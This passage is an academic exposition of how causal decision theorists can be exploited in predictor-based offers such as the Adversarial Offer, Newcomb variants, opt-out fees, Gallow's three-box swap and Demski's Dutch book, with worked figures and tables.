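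Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the sure 0.5, and nothing otherwise, so anyone who takes it gets nothing. An agent who could work out every consequence of his own program would find that whichever option he was going to take was worth less than the other. If he knew that he would take the sure payoff, the other option would be worth 1, and if he knew that he would take the other option, it would be worth nothing. The learning agent avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take the sure option and get 0.5" is correct every time he tests it, so he must eventually expect at least 0.5, and he can earn that much only by taking the sure option almost always.

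They also prove that if one option always guarantees at least a certain payoff, and the agent can identify it efficiently, then the agent's long-run average payoff will be at least that high. In the box sale, declining guarantees that the buyer loses nothing, so a buyer of this kind would stop losing money on average. This result is no guide for someone who faces the sale only once, and it doesn't help the causal theorist either, since these agents also learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. But it does show that a theory can give sensible results for predictable agents, which makes it harder to excuse causal decision theory for failing to.

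### Buyers who can't settle on a box

Some causal theorists deny that their theory recommends buying. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, says he sees no appeal in the idea. He thinks the argument assumes that the buyer evaluates the boxes using the beliefs he had before deliberating. On the version of causal decision theory he prefers, an option must still have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. None of the buyer's three options passes this test. A buyer about to take B1 thinks B2 is the better bet, a buyer about to take B2 thinks the reverse, and a buyer about to decline thinks both boxes are probably full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided, and if the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average.

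If she can foresee it, Schwarz finds neither a stable choice nor a stable state of indecision. He thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality recommends nothing here. The intuition is sound, but it doesn't come from the causal formula. The proof shows that, whatever the buyer believes at a given moment, buying one of the boxes is better than declining by that formula. If the buyer can't settle the matter and ends up buying predictably, the seller makes her profit whether or not his theory recommends the purchase.

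In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) suggests that cases like this may be impossible to set up by ordinary means. His main example is Newcomb insurance, in which an agent chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor got the choice right. An agent who reasons causally about the whole plan keeps changing his mind, because each tentative decision makes another look better. His final choice depends on when time runs out, which is as good as random. Neal concludes that a rule against randomizing amounts to a rule against causal reasoning, and that predicting such an agent with even 80 per cent accuracy would require simulating his thoughts in detail. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

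The bet in Newcomb insurance makes sense only if the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time, but the box seller can profit at any accuracy above 50 per cent if she sets the prize low enough. To show that she can't profit from a dithering buyer, one would have to show that she can't detect even a slight lean toward one box, not just that she can't predict the buyer well.

A more speculative causal strategy relies on the agent suspecting that he is the predictor's simulation of himself, in which case his choice may affect the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, find that this suspicion can justify one-boxing on causal grounds, but their version of causal decision theory also works poorly for agents who can't randomize.

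### Buyers with imprecise probabilities

The proof assumes that the buyer assigns one definite probability to each prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this may be unrealistic, and they suggest a buyer who considers several probability distributions and judges each option by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for that option.

Suppose he is sure that exactly one box is full, but his probability that it is B1 ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. In the worst case, whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of being full, which makes it worth $0.75. Buying it would lose him $0.25 and declining loses nothing, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, as causal theorists recommend. If his probability for the million ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the worst case for either choice is 0.1, which gives an expected $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

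If the buyer's lowest probability for each box is L, he buys when L × V is more than c. The seller profits when (1 − p) × V is less than c. A prize can satisfy both conditions only if L is greater than 1 − p, so she can't profit from a buyer pessimistic enough to have an L of 1 − p or less. Suppose his probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6. A seller who is right 75 per cent of the time can still profit from him. At a prize of $3, he values each box at $1.20 or more and buys one, and she earns her usual $0.25. A seller who is right 55 per cent of the time can't make money from him at any prize.

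A general objection to buyers like this is that a rational agent should always be willing to take one side of a bet or the other, as many philosophers hold. B1 and B2 are roughly the two sides of one bet, since one pays out whenever the other doesn't. On this view, a buyer who refuses to pay $1 for $3 if B1 is full must be willing to pay $2 for $3 if B1 is empty, and B2 offers him that for only $1.

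Bradley (2012) rejects the requirement in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*. He imagines an urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the others are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Someone might refuse to bet on yellow because she doesn't know how many marbles are yellow. Her refusal doesn't mean she thinks yellow is unlikely, so it gives her no reason to bet heavily against yellow.

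Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends the requirement with a pair of bets on, for example, whether it will rain tomorrow. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other has the opposite payoffs. Taking both guarantees $5, so he argues that no rational person would turn both down. This argument doesn't carry over to the box sale, because the buyer may take only one box and so never passes up a certain gain. Elga also restricts his argument to propositions that the agent regards as independent of whether he takes the bet, and the buyer doesn't regard the contents of the boxes as independent of his choice.

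Elga later withdrew the criticism as it applied to the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that someone who follows this rule and knows that both bets are coming will take both, because together they guarantee a gain. He also mentions the drawback that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

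Pessimism can also make a buyer miss a bargain. Suppose a shopkeeper who knows nothing about the buyer has put $3 in one of the two boxes, and the buyer has no idea how she chose it. If his probabilities again range from 0.25 to 0.75, he buys neither box. A customer who treated the boxes as equally likely would buy one, and would make $0.50 on average if his choice was independent of hers.

Pessimism is easier to justify when there is a real opponent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) interprets a set of distributions as a game in which an adversarial bookmaker picks which distribution applies. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller fills the boxes to make the buyer's purchase a bad one, so the buyer has good reason to prepare for the worst.

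But the buyer must not draw conclusions from his own decision to decline. If the seller is right 75 per cent of the time about people who decline, then a buyer who is sure he will decline should think each box is at least 75 per cent likely to be full. Even in the worst case, he then expects a box to contain $2.25 on average, so he wants to buy again. To keep his money, he has to keep using the wider range of probabilities after he has decided, even though his decision is evidence that both boxes are probably full.

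## Predictors that are often wrong but still correlated with the choice

The seller of two boxes can profit even if she is right only 51 per cent of the time. With more boxes, she can profit even if most of her predictions are wrong. A seller with an excellent record can still lose money to every buyer who knows how she predicts. Her profit depends on whether buying a box is evidence that it is empty.

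### When a profitable prize exists

Take any box that costs c and may hold a prize V. Write P(full) for the buyer's probability, just before he chooses, that the prize is in the box, and P(full | bought) for the probability that it is there given that he buys the box. A causal maximizer sees a gain in buying when

P(full) × V > c,

and the seller makes money on average when

P(full | bought) × V < c.

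So the prize must be more than c / P(full) and less than c / P(full | bought). Such a prize exists exactly when P(full | bought) is lower than P(full), that is, when buying the box is evidence that it is empty. Suppose a $1 box is 50 per cent likely to be full, but 49 per cent likely given that the buyer takes it. With a prize of $2.02, the buyer values the box at $1.01 and the seller expects to pay out just under $0.99.

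The seller does best with a prize just above c / P(full). Her expected take per sale then approaches

c × (1 − P(full | bought) / P(full)).

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. A fall from 50 to 49 per cent is worth 2 per cent of the price to the seller, and so is a fall from 10 to 9.8 per cent.

To use the formula, the seller has to know what the buyer believes, which is a problem if she has only one box. Suppose she predicts correctly 75 per cent of the time, charges $1 for the box, and puts $2 in it if she predicts that the buyer won't buy it. A buyer who expects not to buy the box values it at $1.50 and so wants it, while one who expects to buy it values it at $0.50 and so doesn't. She can therefore sell only to someone who didn't expect to buy. A second box solves this problem because, as the proof for two boxes showed, at least one box looks worth buying whatever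 the buyer expects to do.

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski argues more generally that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose causal and evidential expectations for an act differ, but that the loss is negligible if the agent is very unlikely to take that act. In the box sale, for example, a purchase might be very strong evidence that the box is empty, but the seller earns almost nothing if purchases are very rare.

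### Ten boxes and a seller who is usually wrong

Suppose the seller offers n boxes, and the buyer may take one or none. She puts V in each box except the one she predicted he would take. If she predicted that he would take none, she puts V in every box.

Each box is full unless she predicted it, so the buyer's probabilities that the various boxes are full add up to at least n − 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of (n − 1)/n or more. A causal maximizer is certain to buy if V is more than c × n/(n − 1). If the seller is right with probability p whichever box he takes, she profits when V is less than c/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

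p > 1/n,

so the break-even accuracy is what she would achieve by guessing at random. With the smallest prize that guarantees a sale, her take approaches

c − (1 − p) × c × n/(n − 1) = c(np − 1)/(n − 1).

With ten $1 boxes and 20 per cent accuracy, the seller must set the prize between $1.11 and $1.25, and her profit per sale approaches $0.11 as the prize falls toward $1.11. At a prize of $1.12, a hundred sales bring in $100, and she pays out $89.60 to eighty winners and keeps $10.40. A causal maximizer buys because he thinks his favourite box is at least 90 per cent likely to be full, which makes it worth at least $1.008. An evidential maximizer declines because he thinks any box he buys is 80 per cent likely to be full and so worth about $0.90.

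The buyers may not notice that they lose money on average, because four out of five gain 12 cents and the fifth loses his dollar.

| Boxes at $1 | Accuracy | Edge | Prize must be between | Take approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 1 point | $2.00 and $2.04 | $0.020 |
| 10 | 11% | 1 point | $1.11 and $1.12 | $0.011 |
| 100 | 2% | 1 point | $1.01 and $1.02 | $0.010 |
| 2 | 60% | 10 points | $2.00 and $2.50 | $0.20 |
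| 10 | 20% | 10 points | $1.11 and $1.25 | $0.11 |
| 100 | 11% | 10 points | $1.01 and $1.12 | $0.10 |

For a given edge, adding boxes lowers the accuracy she needs but also reduces her profit, which with a hundred boxes is about half what it is with two. Her income becomes steadier, though. With an edge of one point, her expected profit reaches twice its standard error after about 10,000 sales with two boxes on offer, but after only about 800 with a hundred.

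The seller has to fill nine boxes to sell one, though she keeps what is in the boxes the buyer leaves. She could instead put a single prize in a box chosen at random from those she didn't predict. At 20 per cent accuracy, each box has on average a 10 per cent chance of holding the prize, and the box he buys has an 8.9 per cent chance. The prize must be worth between $10 and $11.25, and her average profit per sale again approaches $0.11, because the ratio of the two probabilities is the same as before. But she would need about 2,600 sales for her profit to reach twice its standard error, compared with 64 when she fills nine boxes.

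Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a causal maximizer has to be completely unpredictable to avoid being exploited in this way. That is right if the seller's accuracy is the same for every choice. Otherwise a buyer can be easy to predict and still be safe, as long as he knows how the seller predicts him.

### A seller who always predicts the same box

In the earlier example with two $1 boxes and a $3 prize, suppose the seller has noticed that 80 per cent of buyers take box 1, perhaps because it is nearer. She therefore predicts box 1 every time, leaves it empty and puts the $3 in box 2. Her prediction is correct for 80 per cent of buyers, even though she hasn't studied any of them individually.

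Like the predictor who always forecasts two-boxing, she has a good record but can't tell what any particular buyer will choose. Box 1 is empty whether or not he takes it, so taking it is no evidence about its contents.

The seller makes money as long as nobody knows her rule. Out of a hundred buyers, eighty pay $1 for an empty box and twenty pay $1 for a box containing $3, which leaves her with $40. But anyone who knows the rule, whether a causal or an evidential maximizer, takes box 2 and gains $2. She loses money if more than a third of buyers take box 2. A fifth of those who don't know the rule choose box 2 anyway, so she loses money once more than a sixth of buyers know the rule. If they all know it, her accuracy is zero. Her profit depended on hiding the rule, so it is no evidence against causal decision theory.

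The problem is less obvious when a seller describes her record in the wrong terms. How often a predictor's forecasts come true doesn't determine how often she foresaw a given choice, which also depends on how often she makes each forecast. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this point about base rates in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose a seller has predicted 900 times that someone would take box 1 and 100 times that someone would take box 2. Each kind of prediction was right 80 per cent of the time.

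| | Bought box 1 | Bought box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She predicted box 1 (900 buyers) | 720, empty | 180, full |
| She predicted box 2 (100 buyers) | 20, full | 80, empty |

Of the 260 people who bought box 2, 180 found it full, or 69 per cent. If that rate applies to the next buyer, box 2 is worth $2.08 to him even by the evidential formula, so he should buy it. The seller still earns $400 over the thousand sales, all of it from people who took box 1. Buying box 2 is still slight evidence against its being full, since it was full for 90 per cent of all customers. She could therefore profit from box 2 as well, but only with a prize between $1.11 and $1.44.

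Ruling out such cases requires stating the predictor's accuracy for each choice separately. Gallow does this in his version of Newcomb's problem, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed. An evil genius has already written the agent a cheque, for £1,000,000 if she predicted that he would pay her £1,000 and for £1,000 if she predicted that he would keep his money. She is right about 60 per cent of the people who pay and 60 per cent of those who don't. An evidential maximizer can expect £599,400 if he pays and £400,600 if he doesn't.

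Levi also described a "pseudo Newcomb problem", which Johnson (2025) quotes in *Newcomb's Paradox*. One urn contains 100 opaque boxes, 10 of which hold $1,000,000, and a second urn contains 100 boxes, 90 of which hold $1,000,000. The agent can take either $1,000 plus a random box from the first urn or just a random box from the second. The expected values are $101,000 and $900,000, as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. But here the agent's choice determines which urn his box comes from, so causal and evidential maximizers both choose the second urn. Nothing he could learn about himself would change the odds, whereas in Newcomb's problem the odds could change if he learned the fact about himself on which the predictor based her prediction.

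### What the buyer knows about himself

Suppose half of all buyers are left-leaners, who take box 1 80 per cent of the time, and half are right-leaners, who take box 2 80 per cent of the time. The seller can tell them apart by their handwriting, and she leaves the box each buyer's type favours empty. She correctly predicts 80 per cent of the people who buy box 1 and 80 per cent of those who buy box 2, so base rates are not a problem.

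A buyer who doesn't know which type he is thinks the boxes are equally likely to be full. If he takes box 1, he is probably a left-leaner, so that box is probably empty. With a $3 prize, the seller makes $0.40 on each sale. But a buyer who knows his type learns nothing more from his choice.

| What the buyer knows | Chance that box 1 is full | Chance given that he buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about his type | 50% | 20% |
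| He is a left-leaner | 0% | 0% |
| He is a right-leaner | 100% | 100% |

A left-leaner who knows his type takes box 2 and gains $2. The general condition therefore has to take account of what the buyer knows about himself. If T stands for all of that knowledge, the seller needs

P(full | bought, T) < P(full | T).

Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent would always know enough about himself to remove the correlation, an argument known as the tickle defence. In the version in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), the agent in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once he has noticed whether the tickle is there, his choice gives him no further evidence about what is in the box, so an evidential maximizer takes both boxes.

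Real agents don't get such tickles, but Eells argued that their own beliefs and desires serve the same purpose. Something about the agent must have allowed the predictor to foresee his choice. If he is rational, it can influence that choice only through what he believes and wants. Once he knows these, his choice is no further evidence about the prediction. Eells meant this as a defence of evidential decision theory, which would then agree with causal decision theory that the agent should take both boxes. According to Gallow, José Luis Bermúdez similarly thinks that in realistic cases people can get all the readily available information about the prediction before they choose, so an evidential maximizer would keep his £1,000.

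If Eells is right, the box seller can't make a profit. With two boxes, a causal maximizer always buys one that he thinks is at least 50 per cent likely to be full. If buying it gives him no further evidence about its contents, it is still at least 50 per cent likely to be full given that he bought it. So if his probabilities are well calibrated, the seller predicts his choice correctly no more than half the time. With n boxes, she is right no more than one time in n. A causal theorist who relies on Eells therefore denies that anyone could predict a self-aware buyer better than chance.

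The buyer must know himself well enough to remove the correlation completely, because the seller can profit from even a one-point edge. Knowing most of his own habits would reduce her profit but not eliminate it.

Huttegger also thinks that Eells paid too little attention to how deliberation works. He follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in describing it as a feedback loop. An agent who notices that he is leaning toward one option changes his estimate of what was predicted. That changes the expected values of his options, which may change his leaning. Skyrms showed that, even on Eells's own assumptions, this process does not reliably bring evidential and causal decision theory into agreement. In Huttegger's own models, however, the two theories conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. A buyer whose hand sometimes goes to a box he has decided against may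 fit that description, and a seller who knew about these slips could profit from them.

In the two-box sale, the buyer's reasoning never settles on a box, because if he were certain he would buy one, the other would have the higher causal expected utility. So a buyer who maximizes causal expected utility is still uncertain of his choice when he makes it, and the predictor may have known something about that choice that he didn't.

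Reuben Stern suggests another way out, which is for an agent to regard himself as unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to him. Gallow replies that in Newcomb's problem predictability matters only to evidential decision theorists, because causal theorists will tell an agent to keep his money either way. Under the causal formula, he should also buy a box whether or not the seller can predict him, but if she can, buying costs him money.

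### A fellow prisoner as the predictor

A predictor can do slightly better than chance without special equipment such as a brain scanner. Lewis thought that another person in the same situation could serve as the predictor, which makes the prisoner's dilemma a version of Newcomb's problem.

His two prisoners are in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves his thousand. Neither can influence what the other does, so each is $1,000 better off taking the money. But if both take it, they get $1,000 each instead of the $1,000,000 each they would get if both left it.

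Lewis reaches this case by relaxing the conditions of Newcomb's problem. The prediction could come after the choice, provided that the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could be used to make one, such as simulating the agent by putting a replica in the same situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. A perfect replica would predict the agent's choice very well, but even a poor one might do better than chance, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the nearest available replica is the other prisoner.

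Bermúdez objects that Lewis's argument works only if the prisoners are highly confident that they will choose alike. In that case they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that Lewis never assumed high confidence. With Lewis's payoffs, causal and evidential reasoning conflict once the chance of a match exceeds 50.05 per cent, and at 51 per cent all four outcomes are realistic possibilities.

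Other versions of the dilemma require a much better replica. In a common one, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5 points, and the other gets nothing. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. Let m be the probability that the other player does the same as the agent, whichever he chooses. The evidential expected values are

Cooperate: 3m

Defect: m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

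These are equal when 7m = 5, so an evidential maximizer cooperates only if m is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For any payoffs, call the four outcomes T (defecting alone), R (both cooperating), P (both defecting) and S (cooperating alone). The break-even chance of a match is

(T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

| Version | T / R / P / S | Break-even chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's sums | $1,001,000 / $1,000,000 / $1,000 / $0 | 50.05% |
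| Badici's prison terms | 0 / 1 / 9 / 10 years | 55.6% |
| Points | 5 / 3 / 1 / 0 | 71.4% |
| Lewis's case with a $1,100 prize | $2,100 / $1,100 / $1,000 / $0 | 95.45% |

The threshold is low when the benefit of cooperating together rather than defecting together is large relative to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the last row, the prisoners gain only $100 each from joint cooperation, so each needs to be almost certain that the other will do as he does.

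Lewis's rule that only the average reliability matters doesn't hold in the points version. If a is the chance that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and b is the chance that the other player defects given that the agent does, then cooperating is better when 3a + 4b is more than 5. With a at 60 per cent and b at 85 per cent, an evidential maximizer cooperates. With the figures swapped, he defects, although the average is the same. The two reliabilities count equally in Lewis's version because taking the thousand is worth $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. They count unequally in the points version because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

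A high chance of a match isn't enough if it comes from base rates. Suppose 90 per cent of people defect, and any two of them choose independently. Two people then match 82 per cent of the time, well above 5/7. But the other player has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 0.3 points and defecting 1.4. Howard Sobel used a more extreme case of this kind against Lewis. Each prisoner is nearly certain that both will do the same thing, but on independent grounds, so his own choice is almost no evidence of the other's. Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, holding that a replica must reason in a similar way and not just make similar decisions.

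### Can anyone profit from causal prisoners?

Two causal maximizers in Lewis's dilemma leave with $1,000 each, while two evidential maximizers who are enough alike usually leave with $1,000,000 each. The causal maximizers forgo a gain, but no third party collects it. In *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem*, Pettit (1988) agrees with Lewis that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem but denies that it can be exploited.

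The thesis is easy to accept if exploitation means extracting money. Neither prisoner pays anything, and neither gains from the other's decision to take the thousand. A prisoner who could choose his partner would avoid causal maximizers because they would cost him a million dollars, whereas the box seller wants them as customers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, has suggested that a bookmaker could make money from several very similar causal maximizers without having to predict any of them, by exploiting their inability to coordinate.

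One way to do this is to put two such agents in separate rooms and offer each a red or a blue ticket for $1. A ticket pays $3 unless the other agent has bought the same colour. Each agent is in the position of the buyer with two boxes, with the other agent as the predictor. Whatever an agent thinks the other will do, at least one colour has an even chance or better of paying out, so he buys a ticket. If the two choose the same colour 75 per cent of the time, the bookmaker gains $2 when they match and loses $4 when they don't, for an average profit of $0.50 per pair. As with the boxes, a smaller prize would let her profit from any chance of a match above 50 per cent.

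Self-knowledge helps these agents less than it helped the left-leaner. An agent who realises that people like him favour red will switch to blue, but the other agent is likely to realise the same thing and switch too. To avoid this, they need something that distinguishes them. If they could talk, they could agree that one will buy red and the other blue, and each would gain $2 from the bookmaker. Causal maximizers would keep this agreement, because neither could do better by switching to the other's colour. Talking would not help them in the prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by breaking a promise to cooperate.

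## Fees for avoiding the offer or swapping boxes

In the two-box sale, a causal maximizer loses money on average but not every time, since a quarter of the boxes he buys hold $3. Every purchase is also a good bet by his own formula. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier decision that makes his loss certain.

The seller will offer the boxes on Tuesday on the usual terms. Each box costs $1 and contains $3 if she predicted that the buyer wouldn't take it. She made her prediction on Sunday and is right 75 per cent of the time. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

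### Why a causal maximizer pays

The buyer knows that if the sale goes ahead he will buy a box, though he may not know which. When he chooses on Tuesday, he will value each box without treating his choice as evidence about its contents. On Monday, however, he predicts the result of that future purchase as an outside observer would. Whichever box he takes will be full only one time in four, so his expected return from the sale is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he would rather pay $0.20 to avoid it.

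The causal maximizer could have refused on both Monday and Tuesday and lost nothing. He knows this, but he also knows that he won't refuse on Tuesday. An evidential maximizer who expected to reason causally on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Dutch book depends on expecting to buy on Tuesday, not on reasoning causally on Monday.

A simpler scheme would be to sell him a box and then charge a small fee to return it, which he would pay because he regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it. This fails if he knows beforehand that he can return the box, because he then foresees ending up with no box and a fee to pay, so he doesn't buy. He does pay to opt out of the offer, because he foresees that he would otherwise buy a box and regret it.

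### The accuracy at which the fee becomes acceptable

If a box costs c and the prize is V, the buyer expects to lose c − (1 − p) × V on Tuesday. He pays a fee f on Monday if it is smaller than that loss, which means that

p > 1 − (c − f)/V.

For a $0.20 fee and a $3 prize, the threshold is 1 − 0.80/3, or 73.3 per cent. Oesterheld and Conitzer give only the 75 per cent case, and the other thresholds here are calculations from their payoffs.

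| Fee | Accuracy needed with a $3 prize | Accuracy needed with a $2.10 prize |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 67.0% | 52.9% |
| $0.10 | 70.0% | 57.1% |
| $0.20 | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| $0.25 | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| $0.50 | 83.3% | 76.2% |

If the seller sets the prize just above $2, she can charge some fee at any accuracy above 50 per cent. The highest fee at accuracy p approaches 2p − 1 dollars, which is also her expected profit from selling a box. At 51 per cent accuracy it is almost 2 cents. She profits from every customer because she collects the fee and never has to hand over a prize, so she no longer needs thousands of sales to be confident of making money.

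For the same reason, the seller's income from fees depends on how accurate the buyer thinks she is. She could collect the same fees by exaggerating her record, but she would be deceiving him.

### Gallow's three boxes

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes an agent who pays to swap a box he has just chosen. He must end up with one of three boxes, A, B or C. The predictor put nothing in the box she expected him to end up with. She put $100 in the next box (B after A, C after B, A after C) and a bill charging him $100 in the remaining one. Whichever box he ends up with, there is an 80 per cent chance that she predicted it and a 10 per cent chance that she predicted each of the others.

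The agent names a box for an assistant to fetch. Before leaving, the assistant offers to fetch the next box in the order instead, for $60. The agent knew all along that this offer would come. Suppose the agent named A.

| | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| He swaps to B, before the fee | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Gain from swapping | $100 | $100 | −$200 |

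Swapping gains him $100 unless she predicted C, which has a 10 per cent chance whether he keeps A or swaps. By the causal formula, the swap is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, so he pays the $60. He would also have paid to swap to C if he had named B, or to A if he had named C.

The box he ends up with is empty 80 per cent of the time and otherwise equally likely to hold the $100 or the bill. Its average value is zero, so he loses $60 on average. An evidential maximizer values every box at zero, so he wouldn't pay to swap.

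Gallow gives figures only for 80 per cent accuracy, but his payoffs can be used to calculate the value of the swap for any accuracy p. If the errors still fall evenly on the other two boxes, the chance that she predicted the third box is (1 − p)/2, and the swap is worth

100 × (1 + p)/2 − 200 × (1 − p)/2 = 150p − 50 dollars.

At p = 0.8 this gives Gallow's $70. The agent pays $60 once p exceeds 110/150, or 73.3 per cent, which is by coincidence also the threshold for the $0.20 opt-out fee. He pays some positive fee once p exceeds one-third, the accuracy of a random guess among three boxes. Each percentage point above one-third raises the maximum fee by $1.50, so the assistant could charge almost $25 at 50 per cent accuracy.

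The assumption that the predictor's errors are evenly spread affects whether the agent pays for the swap. If e is the chance that she predicted the third box, the swap is worth 100 − 300e dollars, so the agent pays $60 only if e is below 13.3 per cent. If the predictor were right 80 per cent of the time but all her errors fell on the third box, the swap would be worth only $40.

The loss is certain only if the predictor is perfect. Here, one agent in ten finds $100 and comes out $40 ahead. But every agent who swaps could have saved $60 by naming the box they ended up with at the start and keeping it.

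Gallow also describes an agent who pays $60 just to have the options presented in a different order. In a straight choice between two boxes, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If he doesn't pay, he first decides whether to take A, and if he refuses it he chooses between B and C. He foresees that he would then choose C, so he takes A. If he pays, he first decides whether to take B, and if he refuses it he chooses between A and C. He foresees that he would then choose A, so he takes B. He prefers B to A by $70, so he pays the $60. He could have had B for free by not paying, refusing A and then choosing B.

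Gallow argues that this circle of preferences isn't irrational, because adding a third box changes how the agent should compare the other two. He accepts that the agent still loses the $60.

### Demski's Dutch book

Demski claims that a bookmaker can exploit a gap between causal and evidential expected values, using a Dutch book that needs no opt-out or swap. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet before the decision, while the agent is still predicting his own act, and buys it back during the decision, when the agent is valuing his options causally.

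For example, the two-box sale might have a $3 prize, a predictor with 75 per cent accuracy and a buyer who thinks he is equally likely to take either box. When he chooses, buying B1 has a causal expected value of $0.50 and an evidential expected value of −$0.25.

Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers him a ticket for $0.30. If he buys B1, the ticket pays him $1.50 if the box is empty, and he owes $1.50 if it is full. If he doesn't buy B1, the ticket is void. He expects B1 to be empty three times in four if he buys it, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $1.50 − 0.25 × $1.50) = $0.375 to him, and he buys it.

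While he is choosing a box, the bookmaker offers him $0.15 for the ticket. By the causal formula, B1 is now as likely to be full as empty, so the ticket is worth nothing if he takes B1, and it is void if he takes B2. He therefore sells it, which leaves him with a net loss of $0.15 on the ticket whichever box he takes, in addition to anything he loses on the box.

The bookmaker can take at most the probability of the act times the difference between the act's two expected values in this way. With a $3 prize and a predictor who is right 51 per cent of the time, the difference is 3 cents and the bookmaker can take up to 1.5 cents. With the same prize and accuracy, the box seller would lose money, and no buyer would pay her an opt-out fee. Demski's scheme works at any accuracy above chance, whatever the prize.

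The bookmaker doesn't need to predict the buyer, only to know the two expected values and the probability of the act, all of which the buyer also knows. Demski argues that the buyer observes nothing new between the two deals, and should never have bought the ticket since he sells it whichever box he takes. Demski is replying to the objection that the buyer sells the ticket because he has learned what he is going to do.

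A buyer who foresees that he will sell the ticket for half of what he paid won't buy it, just as he wouldn't buy a box that he expected to pay to return. An earlier version of Demski's argument avoids this problem by offering the second deal whether or not the agent accepted the first. In the example, the bookmaker would offer the buyer $0.15 to take the other side of the ticket even if he had never bought one. Before he chooses, he regards this as a bad bet but foresees that he will accept it. Buying the ticket for $0.30 protects him from it, much as the Monday fee protects him from Tuesday's sale.

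The argument also assumes that the bets don't change how likely the agent is to take each act, and it doesn't cover acts that he is certain not to take. An agent who is certain to two-box in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe, because the two formulas then give two-boxing the same value and differ only on one-boxing. Demski accepts this limit but thinks that realistic agents are rarely so certain. He concludes only that an agent's causal expectations should match his conditional ones for any act that he might take, not that evidential decision theory is correct.

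### Staying undecided

Schwarz's buyer, who stays undecided on Tuesday, has no reason to pay on Monday if the predictor can't foresee which option he will end up taking. The sale is then worth $0.50 to him, and he does better than an evidential maximizer, who makes nothing.

This reply draws on Skyrms's account of deliberation, which ends in an equilibrium, where no option looks better than the agent's present state of mind. Skyrms values a state of indecision as the average value of the options it might lead to, weighted by how strongly the agent leans toward each. If indecision is valued this way, every decision problem has an equilibrium.

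Schwarz argues in *Decision problems without equilibria* that the assumption fails when someone can foresee how indecision will end. Suppose the man in Death in Damascus values dying at −10 and surviving at 0. If he is evenly undecided between the two cities, his indecision is worth −5 by Skyrms's method. But if Death can foresee where he will end up, the man is certain to die, and his indecision is worth −10. He doesn't know which city Death has chosen, so going directly to either one seems to give him an even chance of survival, which is worth −5. He therefore has a reason to decide, but once he settles on a city, the other one looks better.

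The box buyer has the same problem. If the predictor is 75 per cent accurate about how his indecision will end, remaining undecided costs him $0.25 on average, while each box seems to offer an expected gain of $0.50. Schwarz considers whether rationality recommends nothing here, forbids every option or gives no determinate answer, or whether some backup rule applies, but he doesn't settle on any of these views.

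Schwarz does think that paying the $0.20 is a sensible precaution if the buyer expects to make the mistake of buying a box on Tuesday. In that case, causal decision theory hasn't recommended both of the choices that together cause the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer also trace the problem to Tuesday's purchase, but they disagree with Schwarz about whether a buyer who makes that purchase is following causal decision theory. Either way, a buyer who expects to end up with a box should pay the $0.20 if the predictor is more than 73.3 per cent accurate about which box it will be.

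Schwarz also complains that critics treat as orthodox the view that one should maximize expected utility by the beliefs one held before deliberating. He says he has never seen anyone defend it. Gallow replies in a comment on the post that the orthodox view is instead that an option is permissible at a given time if it maximizes expected utility at that time, whether or not the agent has reached an equilibrium. He cites Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) as a defense of this view.

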